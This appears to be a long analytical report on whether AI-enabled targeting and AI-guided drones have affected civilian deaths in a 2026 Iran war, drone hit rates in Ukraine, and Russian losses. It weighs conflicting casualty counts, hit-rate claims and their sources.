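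The review after the strike was also incomplete. US analysts normally assess a notable strike in three stages, and they finished the first two within a week. CNN's sources said the last stage, in which the DIA usually examines all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July. They also said Central Command had restricted the findings to a handful of officers, although other commanders who were still ordering strikes might have learned from them. A US official replied that a separate inquiry was meant to replace the last stage, and that the failures went back years.

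### How many civilians died in Iran?

Counts of the dead in the 2026 war differ mainly in the number of soldiers killed. Human Rights Activists in Iran, the US-based group behind the joint report with Airwars, had documented 3,636 deaths by 7 April. Hengaw, a Norway-based human rights group, counted 7,650. Iran's health ministry has reported 3,528.

| | Human Rights Activists in Iran | Hengaw |
|---|---|---|
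| All deaths | 3,636 | 7,650 |
| Military | 1,221 | 6,620 |
| Civilian | 1,701 | about 1,030 |
| Unclassified | 714 | none listed |
| Civilian share | 47% to 66% | about 13% |

The civilian figure for Hengaw is its total minus its count of military deaths, so it is correct only if both cover the same period. The figure for Human Rights Activists in Iran is a range because it is unclear how many of the 714 unclassified people were civilians.

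The two groups' civilian counts are much closer than their civilian shares. Even if all the unclassified dead were civilians, the higher count would be 2,415, a little more than twice the lower one. The shares differ about fivefold because Hengaw found more than five times as many dead soldiers. Human Rights Activists in Iran says its own military count is too low because the government conceals such deaths and the group hears mostly about senior officers and people killed in cities. Other estimates are also much higher. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, reported at least 4,700 military deaths by 31 March, and Israeli intelligence claimed more than 6,000 by mid-March, though armies have an interest in reporting high enemy deaths.

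The 1,701 documented civilian deaths and Hengaw's count of 6,620 military deaths together imply that about 20% of those killed were civilians. Counting every unclassified death as civilian raises the share to 27%. Both figures are well below most estimates for Gaza, but many strikes in Iran hit military bases, so the low share is not evidence that AI identified targets better there.

Timing and access also affect the counts. On 3 March the Iranian Red Crescent reported more than 600 civilian deaths, while Human Rights Activists in Iran reported 1,097. March counts that included more than 170 deaths at the Minab school are probably about 15 too high, since later investigations lowered that toll. The April totals leave out deaths in later fighting. Human Rights Activists in Iran documented 48 more deaths between 8 and 17 July, 20 of them civilians, while Iran's government said American attacks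 that month killed more than 30 civilians.

The Minab strike accounts for about 9% of the 1,701 civilian deaths. One bad record can therefore noticeably raise a campaign's toll, even if the great majority of targets are correct. These counts don't show how many of the other civilians died in strikes that software had proposed.

### Civilians and drones in Ukraine

The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine attributed about 580 civilian deaths and 3,300 injuries to short-range drones in 2025, up from about 230 deaths and 1,500 injuries in 2024. These drones caused nearly a quarter of the roughly 2,500 civilian deaths the monitors recorded in 2025.

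The UN figures don't separate drones with guidance software from those without it, so they can't show whether the rise came from AI guidance or from the much larger number of drones in use in 2025.

UN monitors have pointed out that a drone's camera should help its operator tell civilians from soldiers. In 2025 a separate UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone units in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians. The pilots could often see whom they were attacking. Software that identified people more accurately would not have saved those victims, because the pilots intended to attack civilians.

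A Russian drone may have killed three Ukrainians in July 2026 without a pilot choosing them. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 24 August 2026) summarises a New York Times report on the attack. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused with no human involved in the decision. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer, which the company does not sell in Russia but which buyers can get through resale markets. The drone could therefore have run software that selects targets, but the computer's presence does not prove that software chose the people killed.

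If the experts are right, no civilian in the UN figures for 2025 was killed by a Russian drone that had chosen its own target. Even if all three people killed in July were civilians, they would be a tiny fraction of the civilian deaths from short-range drones. The greater concern is how such drones would affect civilians if they became common. A pilot who notices a child may turn away, whereas an autonomous drone would do so only if its software recognised the child and its designers had programmed it to stop. But an autonomous drone that attacked only tanks might be less dangerous to civilians than a pilot who hunts civilians.

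### The case that AI spares civilians

Supporters of AI-enabled targeting can point out that people made the mistake in Belgrade without AI, and perhaps made the mistake in Minab without it too. Software could also help to find such mistakes. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want target lists automatically checked against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. This check might have worked in Minab. The school had been online for years, with dozens of photographs of its pupils, according to a Reuters investigation that Airwars cites.

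Suppose an army has 1,000 old target records, and 20 of the buildings listed are now in civilian use. Software flags 15 of those 20, along with 50 sites that are still military. If each check takes two hours, analysts can examine the 65 flagged sites in 130 hours instead of the 2,000 hours needed for the whole list. They would miss five civilian buildings, but with no checks they would miss all 20. The benefit disappears if commanders ignore the warnings, as CNN's sources say they did before the Minab strike.

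Greater precision can spare civilians more directly. Terminal guidance could keep a jammed drone on course for a truck instead of letting it crash into a nearby house. Precision also lets an army use a smaller charge. But if the pilot has chosen a civilian car, the same guidance makes the people inside more likely to die. The attack on the Minab school was a precision strike, so a more accurate missile would not have saved the children.

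The casualty data from Iran and Ukraine cannot show whether an AI system has spared civilians. Airwars, the Iranian rights groups and the UN monitors record victims, places and often weapons, but not whether software proposed the target or warned against it. They also can't count people who survived because an officer cancelled a strike. To find out whether AI spared civilians, researchers would need military records of every proposed target, including the rejected ones, along with what the software recommended and what investigators later found at the site.

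Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that does not assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse. In his experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and software that just copies existing procedures can make the same mistakes faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

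## Do AI-guided drones hit more often?

AI guidance probably makes drones hit more often where the enemy jams them, because it deals with a major cause of misses, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Many writers repeat that AI raised the hit rate of Ukraine's FPV drones from 30–50% to about 80%, but the 80% figure began as a forecast. The most detailed count of hits and misses comes from a single team that flew without AI.

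### Why piloted drones miss

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its sorties. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that the drone hit its intended target and exploded in 43% of sorties. Enemy jamming, which overwhelms the radio link between pilot and drone with noise, brought down the drone in 31%. Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about accounted for another 3%, and interference from other drones for at least 3% more. In about 10% of sorties, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed. The remaining 10% or so failed for other reasons, such as flat batteries or pilots flying into trees or power lines.

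The link can also fail without jamming. The pilot may be 10 kilometres away, and as the drone descends, hills and buildings block the signal. Some pilots make the drone climb, point it at the target and hope momentum will carry it there after they lose control. This makes it much harder to hit something as small as a doorway.

Moving targets are hard to hit even when the link between pilot and drone works. CSIS reports that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A truck at 50 km/h covers 28 to 42 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left.

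### How terminal guidance works

With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone towards a truck. When the truck appears on the screen, the pilot places a marker on it and hands over control. The software then follows the truck from one camera image to the next and steers towards it, even if the link to the pilot fails. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a test pilot for the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law locks a drone onto an old car and lets go of the control stick, and the drone flies itself to the car.

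The pilot has to mark the target before the link fails, so it matters how far from the target the software can take over. Russian portable jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, according to CSIS. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that early versions of Underdog, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could take over for the last 400 metres. A pilot attacking a protected vehicle therefore had only 100 to 200 metres in which to hand over control. By summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres, which gave the pilot far more time. But larger jammers cover wider areas and may cut the link before the pilot has found a target, in which case terminal guidance alone cannot help.

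Fibre-optic control solves the same problem without AI, and the cable keeps working when a hill blocks the line of sight. Jajcay, who had not flown these drones himself, says the cable can snag and the drone cannot easily circle or double back. In mid-2025 a drone with ten kilometres of cable also cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. Even so, most of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses are fibre-optic.

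Some drones can also search for targets on their own. Their software has to recognise a truck, whereas terminal guidance only has to follow the object that the pilot marked. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the National Guard's Azov corps said that its drones could find and attack a target without an operator, but that corps policy left the decision to the operator. A searching drone can fly accurately but attack the wrong thing, such as a truck that burned out last week, and a hit rate that counts every impact would record that as a success.

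### Where the 80% comes from

In July 2024, Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at the Ukrainian government's defence accelerator Brave1, told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets with 30% to 50% of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80% (Reuters, in the Kyiv Post). Fifteen months later, Kirichenko (2025) wrote in an essay for the US Army War College that AI had already raised the rate from 30–50% to around 80%. He gives no measurement, and his numbers are the same as Makarchuk's, so he may well have presented the forecast as an actual result.

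Defensemirror.com's *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024) similarly claims a rise from 50% to 80% within one year. It attributes the rise to a scout drone that recognises soldiers and vehicles. If that is right, the gain came at least partly from finding targets better, so it is poor evidence that terminal guidance helps.

CSIS gives the largest improvement for small drones, from 10–20% to 70–80%, and says this makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. It bases the figures on agreement among several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies. They had direct experience, but some also sold the technology, and people in a small industry can all repeat the same number without having measured it.

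The gain also depends on how skilled the pilot replaced by the software is. According to the same CSIS study, highly skilled operators hit 30% to 50% of the time. Going from there to 70–80% multiplies the hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7, while starting from 10–20% multiplies it by 3.5 to eight. CSIS also notes that operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius", which means it will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

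Two other figures come from manufacturers. A venture led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt claims a direct-hit rate above 70% for its small attack drone, the Bumblebee, in a sales pamphlet described by DroneXL (2026). The president of the US company Shield AI says in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions using its software hit at least 75% of the time, and that jamming had cut the rate for GPS-guided munitions to below 5%. FPV drones generally don't use GPS, so the 5% is not a baseline for them.

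| Claimed hit rate | Origin | Targets | Were early failures counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43%, without AI | Jajcay's count for his own team | Mostly targets that another weapon had already hit | Failures after take-off, yes; cancelled missions, no |
| 30–50%, forecast to reach 80% | A Brave1 official, in the Kyiv Post | Unspecified | Unclear |
| 50% to 80% | Defensemirror.com, second-hand | Soldiers and vehicles | Unclear |
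| 10–20% to 70–80% | Interviews by CSIS | Various, including tanks and trenches | Unclear |
| Over 70% | Maker's pamphlet, in DroneXL | Unclear | Unclear |
| Under 5% to at least 75% | Company president, in Aviation Week | Unclear | Unclear |

Technicians, including a captain who integrates new equipment into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. AI guidance could still raise hit rates a lot under jamming, when a pilot who might otherwise beat the software can't see the target.

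The newspaper describes one such case near the Russian border. Jammers had stopped two attempts to hit a warehouse with ordinary drones. A Bumblebee then lost its link during the final dive but still hit the building, though it was unclear whether the strike harmed anyone inside.

### What counts as a launch

A hit rate can depend heavily on which failures it includes. Jajcay found that a quarter of his team's drones had faults that kept them from taking off. Suppose a unit receives 100 drones and 25 never take off. Another 15 crash before the pilot finds a target. The pilots lock the other 60 onto targets, and 48 hit. The hit rate is 48% for the drones delivered, 64% for those launched, and 80% for those that locked on, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 80% figure.

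Jajcay's figures also allow a rough check on whether 80% is plausible. About 53% of his team's sorties reached the target, and the warhead worked in about 81% of those, for a hit rate of 43%. If software had prevented every loss to jamming and interference, another 37% of sorties would have reached the target. With equally unreliable warheads, the hit rate would then have been about 73%. Even if every drone had arrived, it would have been only 81%, so an 80% hit rate by Jajcay's definition would require nearly every drone to reach the target, or better warheads. If duds count as hits, preventing those losses alone would bring the rate to 90%.

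Guidance could also produce more hits without improving the hit rate. Jajcay's success rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions that headquarters requested but the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. This implies the team declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests. It could have accepted some of these with drones that cope with jamming. Those missions would be harder than average, so the hit rate might fall while the number of hits rose.

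Extra hits don't always do much extra damage, either. Most of the team's sorties attacked targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. Fewer than a tenth of its missions were strikes that only an FPV drone could have carried out.

### How many drones does one hit take?

The table shows the average number of launches per hit, which is one divided by the hit rate. It also shows how many drones give at least a 90% chance of a hit, because a commander who needs a particular truck destroyed may need more than the average. The costs use Jajcay's figure of about $500 per sortie.

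| Hit rate | Average launches per hit | Launches for a 90% chance | Average cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 11 | $2,500 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 5 | $1,250 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 | $625 |

CSIS reports that The Fourth Law's guidance module cost $50 to $100. Adding $100 to each drone raises the cost per hit to $750 at an 80% hit rate, still well below the cost at a 40% hit rate. The saving is largest for units with poor pilots. CSIS says guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. But eight or nine attempts imply a hit rate of only 11% to 13%, close to Makarchuk's figure for beginners.

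The third column assumes that each launch is an independent attempt. But a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the next ten, so sending more radio-controlled drones may achieve little. AI guidance or a cable could then help more than the table suggests.

### How common AI guidance had become by 2026

AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024. *Ukraine Rolls Out Dozens of AI Systems to Help Its Drones* (Hunder, 2024) reports that a Ukrainian official said in October that the country was using dozens of AI systems on its drones, but that Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described this as small-scale use. In March 2025, Breaking Defense reported that Kate Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on half of the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5%.

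AI-guided drones were probably a small share of the drones Ukraine used in 2025. In the middle of that year, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reported that some guidance systems were in thousands of drones by November. NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 of its Underdog guidance modules by the end of the year. Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's FPV production in 2025 at 4.5 million, so NORDA's modules were enough for about 1% of them. If ten companies had each delivered as many, the share would have been only 11%. In December, the New York Times wrote that drones under full human control remained "far more abundant" and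 caused most battlefield wounds.

The number of AI-guided drones grew in 2026, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of their share of all drones. Germany agreed to pay about €90 million for 50,000 Shrike FPVs with AI for Ukraine, according to ZN.UA's *Німеччина купує для України 50 тис. дронів зі штучним інтелектом*. The order is one of the largest of its kind, but it equals only 0.5% of the 10 million drones a year that President Zelensky says Ukraine now makes (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres, but NPR does not say how many of these drones they have.

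The clearest change in 2026 was in "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes well behind the front. The best known is the Hornet, an American fixed-wing drone from the same Schmidt venture as the Bumblebee. The Azov officer told TWZ that the basic model reaches 50 kilometres, and that his corps began using modified versions in combat in January or February. By June the corps's drones could reach 250 kilometres. Axe estimates that Ukraine makes tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year. Even if all of them had AI, they would be less than 1% of Ukraine's total drone output, but they can reach fuel tankers and trucks that ordinary FPVs cannot.

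RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 that analysts had assessed, or about four a day. The true number is probably higher, because armies do not publish evidence of every strike. The deputy drone commander of a Ukrainian special forces detachment says the detachment now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it once did in a week (Okunev, *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*).

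A sevenfold rise in strikes doesn't mean the hit rate rose sevenfold. The commander credited the Hornet, but also better tactics, more experienced crews, closer work with intelligence and faster decisions. The Hornet is also cheaper and more plentiful than Ukrainian drones of similar range, so crews can launch far more of them. If a crew once launched two drones a day and hit with one, and now launches 14 and hits with seven, its daily strikes have risen sevenfold with no change in accuracy.

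Russia has developed similar weapons, but their numbers are less clear. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes two drones that reportedly choose their own targets. Ukrainian forces intercepted one of them, the V2U, near Pokrovsk in October 2025, and Russia unveiled the other, the Geran-4, in 2026. Frontliner gives no production figures for either, and the interception shows that Russia has used the V2U but not how many it has.

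### Countermeasures

Defenders can turn to other methods as jamming becomes less useful. Russia has hung nets over roads far behind the front and posted men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical routes, according to the Azov officer. It also uses interceptor drones and mobile air defences. The officer estimated that electronic warfare makes up about 10% of all efforts to counter drones. For Jajcay's team, enemy jamming caused 54% of the failures after take-off. The two figures measure different things, and Jajcay's team flew short-range drones more than a year earlier. But if nets and guns now stop most drones, software that only defeats jamming will add fewer hits than it would have for his team.

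Russian crews have also painted trucks with black and white stripes. Experts cited in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) say the pattern is meant to confuse software trained on ordinary vehicles. A Hornet operator told Okunev that his crew welcomed the paint, but he would be unlikely to admit it if the stripes worked. The paint should matter most against drones that search for targets on their own, because a pilot who can see the truck doesn't need software to recognise it. Bold stripes might even make the truck easier for a pilot to spot.

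Guidance software also performs worse in conditions that a demonstration can leave out. When NORDA showed its module to The New York Times, the drone chased one slow car in daylight, with no other traffic and no power lines or branches in the way. People in the industry told Pavlov and Hunder that the software often still needed improvement and that its performance depended on battlefield conditions.

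An advantage can disappear within months. Ukraine's FP-1, a long-range attack drone, seems to have surprised Russian air defences when it appeared in late 2024. It then went through a "long and steep decline" in effectiveness, and its maker saw signs of recovery only in 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russia had captured and dismantled a Hornet by May 2026 but did not get its software. The Azov officer said that "in three months everything can change", from navigation to control systems.

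Piloted drones also become less effective over time. Makarchuk said in 2024 that the share of FPVs hitting their targets was constantly falling. A fair comparison therefore needs data on AI-guided and piloted drones from the same place and month. If the hit rate of AI-guided drones fell from 80% to 50% over half a year while that of piloted drones fell from 40% to 20%, the AI-guided drones would be much less effective than before, but their hit rate would have gone from twice that of piloted drones to two and a half times.

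## Has AI raised the rate of losses in Ukraine?

Ukraine's military says Russia lost 68,104 soldiers in November 2026, more than in any earlier month of the war. Guidance software had been spreading among Ukrainian drone units for about two years, and AI-guided drones very likely caused some of those losses. But Russian losses barely changed for most of those two years, then jumped when Russia intensified its ground attacks. The jump is too big for better guidance alone to explain.

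### Who counts what

The record comes from Ukraine's General Staff, which publishes a running total of Russian "personnel losses". UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* describes the figure as an estimate of killed and wounded. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Nearly 214,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*, the General Staff gives no breakdown, and most observers think the total also includes missing and captured soldiers. The General Staff also has an interest in reporting a high number. Hancock (2026) reports in *Official Data Shows 450,000 Russians Killed in War, Death Rate Accelerating* that Russia has not disclosed its losses since September 2022.

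Independent Russian journalists count deaths instead. Mediazona, the BBC's Russian service and volunteers keep a list of named dead soldiers, which passed 200,000 names in February 2026. The list gives a solid minimum but is a poor guide to the pace of the war. Meduza's *Four years, 200,000 confirmed dead, yet major cities remain largely untouched* (2026) reports that 35,000 names were added in a single month for reasons unrelated to events at the front.

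To estimate all deaths, Mediazona and Meduza compare the names with Russia's public registry of inheritance cases. In May 2026, they estimated that 352,000 men aged 18 to 59 had been killed by the end of 2025 (Mediazona, *352,000 deaths in four years*). About 90,000 of them were soldiers whom courts had declared dead or missing without a body, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian independent media update estimate of Russian losses*.

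A much larger source appeared in November 2026, when hackers gave journalists death records from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. Mediazona reduced tens of millions of overlapping entries to 11.7 million deaths from all causes since 2021 (*Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026)). It checked these against its own list, the inheritance registry, court rulings and published statistics, and is confident that the data is genuine. Journalists had more doubts about Russian loss records that Ukrainian intelligence released in 2025, which a Mediazona editor said had "glaring omissions" (Meduza's *Counting bodies, casting doubts* (2025)).

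Newsrooms found between 474,000 and 499,000 military deaths registered in the Rosstat data. Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) attributes the differences to how each newsroom treated unclear causes of death and incomplete records. Estimates that also include deaths not yet registered vary much more, from 611,000 to over 720,000. The lowest, by the outlet iStories, excludes people declared dead by a court.

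Nobody has leaked a comparable database for Ukraine. CSIS bases its figures for both armies' losses on US and British intelligence estimates, open-source reporting and battlefield analysis, according to LBC. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* puts Ukrainian casualties at 525,000 to 625,000 by June 2026, including 125,000 to 150,000 dead. In *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts*, CSIS warns that such estimates are imprecise and that the various sides have reasons to distort them.

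### The monthly series

The table turns these totals into monthly averages. The last two rows are the General Staff's own monthly figures.

| Period | Russian casualties per month | Estimated Russian deaths per month | Ukrainian casualties per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | at least 15,000, averaged over 2022–23 | 2,000 | 11,000–13,000, averaged over 2022–25 |
| 2023 | same average | 4,200 | same average |
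| 2024 | at most 36,000 | 7,800 | same average |
| 2025 | 35,000 | 8,200, without court declarations | same average |
| January–June 2026 | 30,000–34,000 | no comparable figure | about 4,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 41,000–49,000 | no comparable figure | no figure |
| October 2026 | 54,400 | no comparable figure | no figure |
| November 2026 | 68,104 | no comparable figure | no figure |

Several cells are approximate. The 2025 figure comes from CSIS's estimate of 425,000 casualties that year, given in Radio Moldova's *CSIS report*. The 2024 figure is an upper limit, because the General Staff's count for 2026 had passed its record total for 2024 by the time it reached 432,519. The 2022–23 average is based on what remains of CSIS's total after subtracting 2024 and 2025. The July to September range is based on the assumption that CSIS's rate for the first half of 2026 matches the General Staff's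 count, which averaged 36,300 a month from January to September.

The deaths for the first three years come from the inheritance study, as reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Researchers put Russian death toll in Ukraine at over 160,000* (2025) and Militarnyi's *Journalists Find 219,000 Russian War Deaths Through Public Records*. The 2025 figure is the 261,000 ordinary deaths in the May estimate minus the deaths for those three years.

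Russian casualties more than doubled between 2022–23 and 2024, when few drones still had AI guidance. They then stayed near 35,000 a month for a year and a half while AI guidance spread, and rose steeply in the second half of 2026.

The death counts show different increases for 2025. Ordinary deaths in the inheritance study rose by only about 5% from the year before, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the average at 240 killed a day in 2024 and 390 in 2025. Much of the difference comes from missing soldiers. In *Western analysts say Russia is on track to losing 50,000 soldiers* (2026), Meduza showed that courts had begun declaring missing men dead in large numbers, so soldiers who went missing in 2022 or 2023 were recorded as deaths in 2025. Meduza thought losses had risen that year to at most 600 deaths a day, a smaller increase than the records suggested.

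The Rosstat leak makes all the earlier death figures look low. Mediazona's estimate of about 700,000 deaths by September 2026 averages 12,700 a month over the whole war. The new estimate adds missing soldiers from every year of the war, so the 348,000 difference from May's figure of 352,000 does not represent nine months of deaths. Hancock reports that the death rate in the leaked data was accelerating, but some of the dates are unreliable. When a record lacked the exact day of death, Rosstat sometimes filled in the date of registration, which moves old deaths into later months.

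### What share of casualties do drones cause?

Writers on the war often say that drones cause 70–80% of casualties. The figure's origin is unclear, and they rarely say who counted, whose casualties it includes or which period it covers. CSIS now says drones cause over 90% of Russian casualties but attributes this only to "some estimates". Molloy's 80% covers battlefield casualties in general, and Fedorov's 95% is a share of strikes.

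The way Ukraine confirms losses could inflate drones' share of casualties. Fedorov, then defence minister, said in January 2026 that video documents Russia's losses, according to Novinite's *Human Waves, Tiny Gains*. Drones film their own attacks, but often nobody films a soldier who steps on a mine in a wood. If drones caused 60 of 100 casualties, and video captured 54 of those but only 12 of the other 40, drones would account for 82% of confirmed casualties.

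Many casualties also have more than one cause. A mine may stop a vehicle before drones attack the crew, and most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit. Attributing each casualty to the last weapon that struck would overstate the share caused by drones.

Medical records could provide an independent check, but little research has appeared. *Pattern of blast injuries* (Neubert, Seidelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 125 studies of people injured in explosions. Its search, last updated in March 2025, found no study from Ukraine that met the review's criteria. Even good hospital data would miss soldiers who died before reaching a surgeon, and records from Ukrainian hospitals would mainly cover Ukrainians injured by Russian weapons.

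### One day's figures

On 8 November 2026, Ukraine's General Staff reported 2,980 Russian losses, the highest daily number of the war. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the country's separate military branch for drones, claimed 801 of them (281 killed and 520 wounded). *One Russian soldier every 29 seconds* (Zoria, 2026) reports that this was the branch's third daily record in eight days.

The branch therefore claimed 27% of the day's losses. The share for all drones must be higher, because ordinary brigades, the National Guard and special forces fly their own, but it can't be calculated from the branch's figure alone. It would be 34% if other units' drones caused 200 of the 2,980 losses, and 80% if they caused about 1,580, in which case the branch would account for a third of the losses caused by drones.

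The two counts may also not be comparable. The General Staff's total probably includes missing and captured soldiers, whereas the branch listed only killed and wounded. Two units could claim the same casualty. The 801 includes casualties from both piloted and AI-guided drones, so it doesn't show the software's effect.

If the branch's count is right, 35 of every 100 Russian soldiers its drones hit were killed, or one killed for every 1.85 wounded. The traditional assumption of three wounded for each death implies 25 deaths per 100 casualties. Applying the branch's ratio to all losses in November would give about 23,900 deaths instead of 17,000, or 40% more.

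Other estimates of the ratio vary widely:

| Basis | Killed per 100 casualties |
|---|---|
| CSIS, to the end of 2025 | up to 27 |
| CSIS, to June 2026 | 29–32 |
| Drone branch, 8 November 2026 | 35 |
| Mediazona's estimate of deaths, divided by CSIS and General Staff casualties, to September 2026 | about 46 |
| Tannehill, September 2026 | 56 |

The last figure comes from *What Record Russian Losses Mean* (Tannehill, 2026), a commentary that attributes an estimate of about 50,000 casualties in September, including 28,000 killed, to Ukraine and NATO. The row above it combines figures from different sources, so its ratio may be high only because the casualty totals are too low.

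Reports differ on whether President Zelensky's figure for Russian losses in December 2025 counts only deaths. Novinite reports that he put the number killed at 35,000, up from 14,000 a year earlier, while Radio Moldova reports the same 35,000 as soldiers "lost". The number probably doesn't count only deaths, because it matches CSIS's monthly average for killed and wounded together in 2025. The difference affects the trend, since the number killed in Novinite's report more than doubled over the year, while the Ukrainian General Staff's total losses were lower in December 2025 than in December 2024.

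The share of deaths could plausibly be high without AI. CSIS describes a "kill zone" 20 to 40 kilometres deep in which drones make movement difficult, so medics may be unable to reach a wounded man before another drone finds him. But the count is doubtful, because a pilot watching through a camera can't always tell a dead man from an unconscious one, and loses sight of a wounded man who crawls under trees. If the branch missed half of the wounded on 8 November, the real ratio was 21 killed per 100 casualties, below the traditional figure.

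### Why did Russian losses rise in 2026?

A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much guidance software could have added to Russian losses. Suppose drones cause 80% of Russian casualties and guidance doubles a drone's chance of hitting. If Ukraine had switched every drone from manual control to AI guidance, Russian casualties would have risen by 80%, which is less than the 88% by which November's losses exceeded the January to September average. Far fewer drones actually switched. If the share of guided drones rose from 5% to 20% during the year, which is a generous guess, casualties would have risen by about 11%.

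The calculation assumes that Ukraine launched the same number of drones and that Russia exposed the same number of soldiers. Neither assumption held in autumn 2026. In RUSI's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, published in November, Jack Watling described frequent Russian attacks with "a massive commitment of manpower and fires" at both ends of the "fortress belt", a chain of fortified cities in Donetsk.

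Watling puts Russia's casualties at more than 35,000 a month and calls that rate unprecedented, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts. The General Staff had just reported 54,400 for October, and CSIS's average for 2025 was already 35,000 a month. He may be counting only deaths or permanent losses, but he doesn't say so.

Russian orders increased Russia's losses in the attacks. In *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026), the 1st Azov Corps, which fights near Dobropillia, says that Russian officers receive deadlines for taking ground and cannot call off a failing attack. The corps attributes this partly to Moscow's wish to show progress during peace talks. It had a reason to credit the AI-guided Hornets it flies, but in this statement it blamed the orders.

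Losses were also concentrated where Russia attacked hardest. Zelensky said about 200 Russians a day were being killed around Dobropillia in October. At that rate, 6,200 would have died there over the month. That would be roughly a third of all Russian deaths that month if 35% of Russia's losses were fatal. But the Azov corps and its Hornet drones are there too, so we can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of the drones by location alone.

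Russian losses also surged in the autumn of 2024, before AI guidance was common. Deaths peaked that November at up to 3,000 a week, according to the inheritance study, and the General Staff's total for December set a record that stood until October 2026. A large autumn surge can therefore occur without much AI, but it doesn't happen every year. Losses in November 2025 were less than half of those in November 2026.

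Watling expected late November weather to make Ukrainian drones less efficient, but also thought that Russian soldiers and supplies would become easier to hit as vegetation died back. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, found that Russian ground attacks fell to their lowest daily rate in five weeks in the last week of November, though the month as a whole had the highest losses of the war.

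If AI has raised losses, it has most likely done so through the Hornet's strikes on supply lines. The direct toll must be small, because analysts assessed only about four strikes a day on logistics vehicles in May, when Russia was losing around 1,000 soldiers a day. The indirect toll could be much larger, since soldiers without trucks may have to walk further through the kill zone, carry less food and ammunition, and wait longer for evacuation. Nobody has published an estimate of how many casualties this caused.

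A RUSI analyst quoted in the institute's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* accepts that drones contributed to Ukraine's improvement but thinks "much more of it" came from combining drones with infantry, artillery and other weapons. This is a judgment, not a measurement, and it mainly explains why Ukraine was coping better and losing fewer soldiers, rather than why Russian losses rose in the autumn.

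### Losses per square kilometre

Comparing losses with the ground Russia gained partly corrects for the scale of its offensives. The next table uses the total ground Russia took for some periods and the net change after subtracting Ukrainian gains for others.

| Period | Russian casualties | Ground gained | Casualties per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to mid-2025 | at most 645,000 | about 5,000 km² taken | at most 130 |
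| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | about 450,000 | 2,885 km² net | about 156 |
| October 2026 | 54,400 | about 140 km² taken | about 390 |
| November 2026 | 68,104 | 196 km² taken | about 350 |
| November 2026, net | 68,104 | under 20 km² | over 3,400 |

The territory figure for the first period and the mid-2025 casualty total come from CSIS, as reported in Defence Blog's *CSIS*. The net territorial gain for the second period comes from Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, July 15, 2026* (2026). The autumn figures come from Saillofest's *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (2026), which uses data from the Institute for the Study of War.

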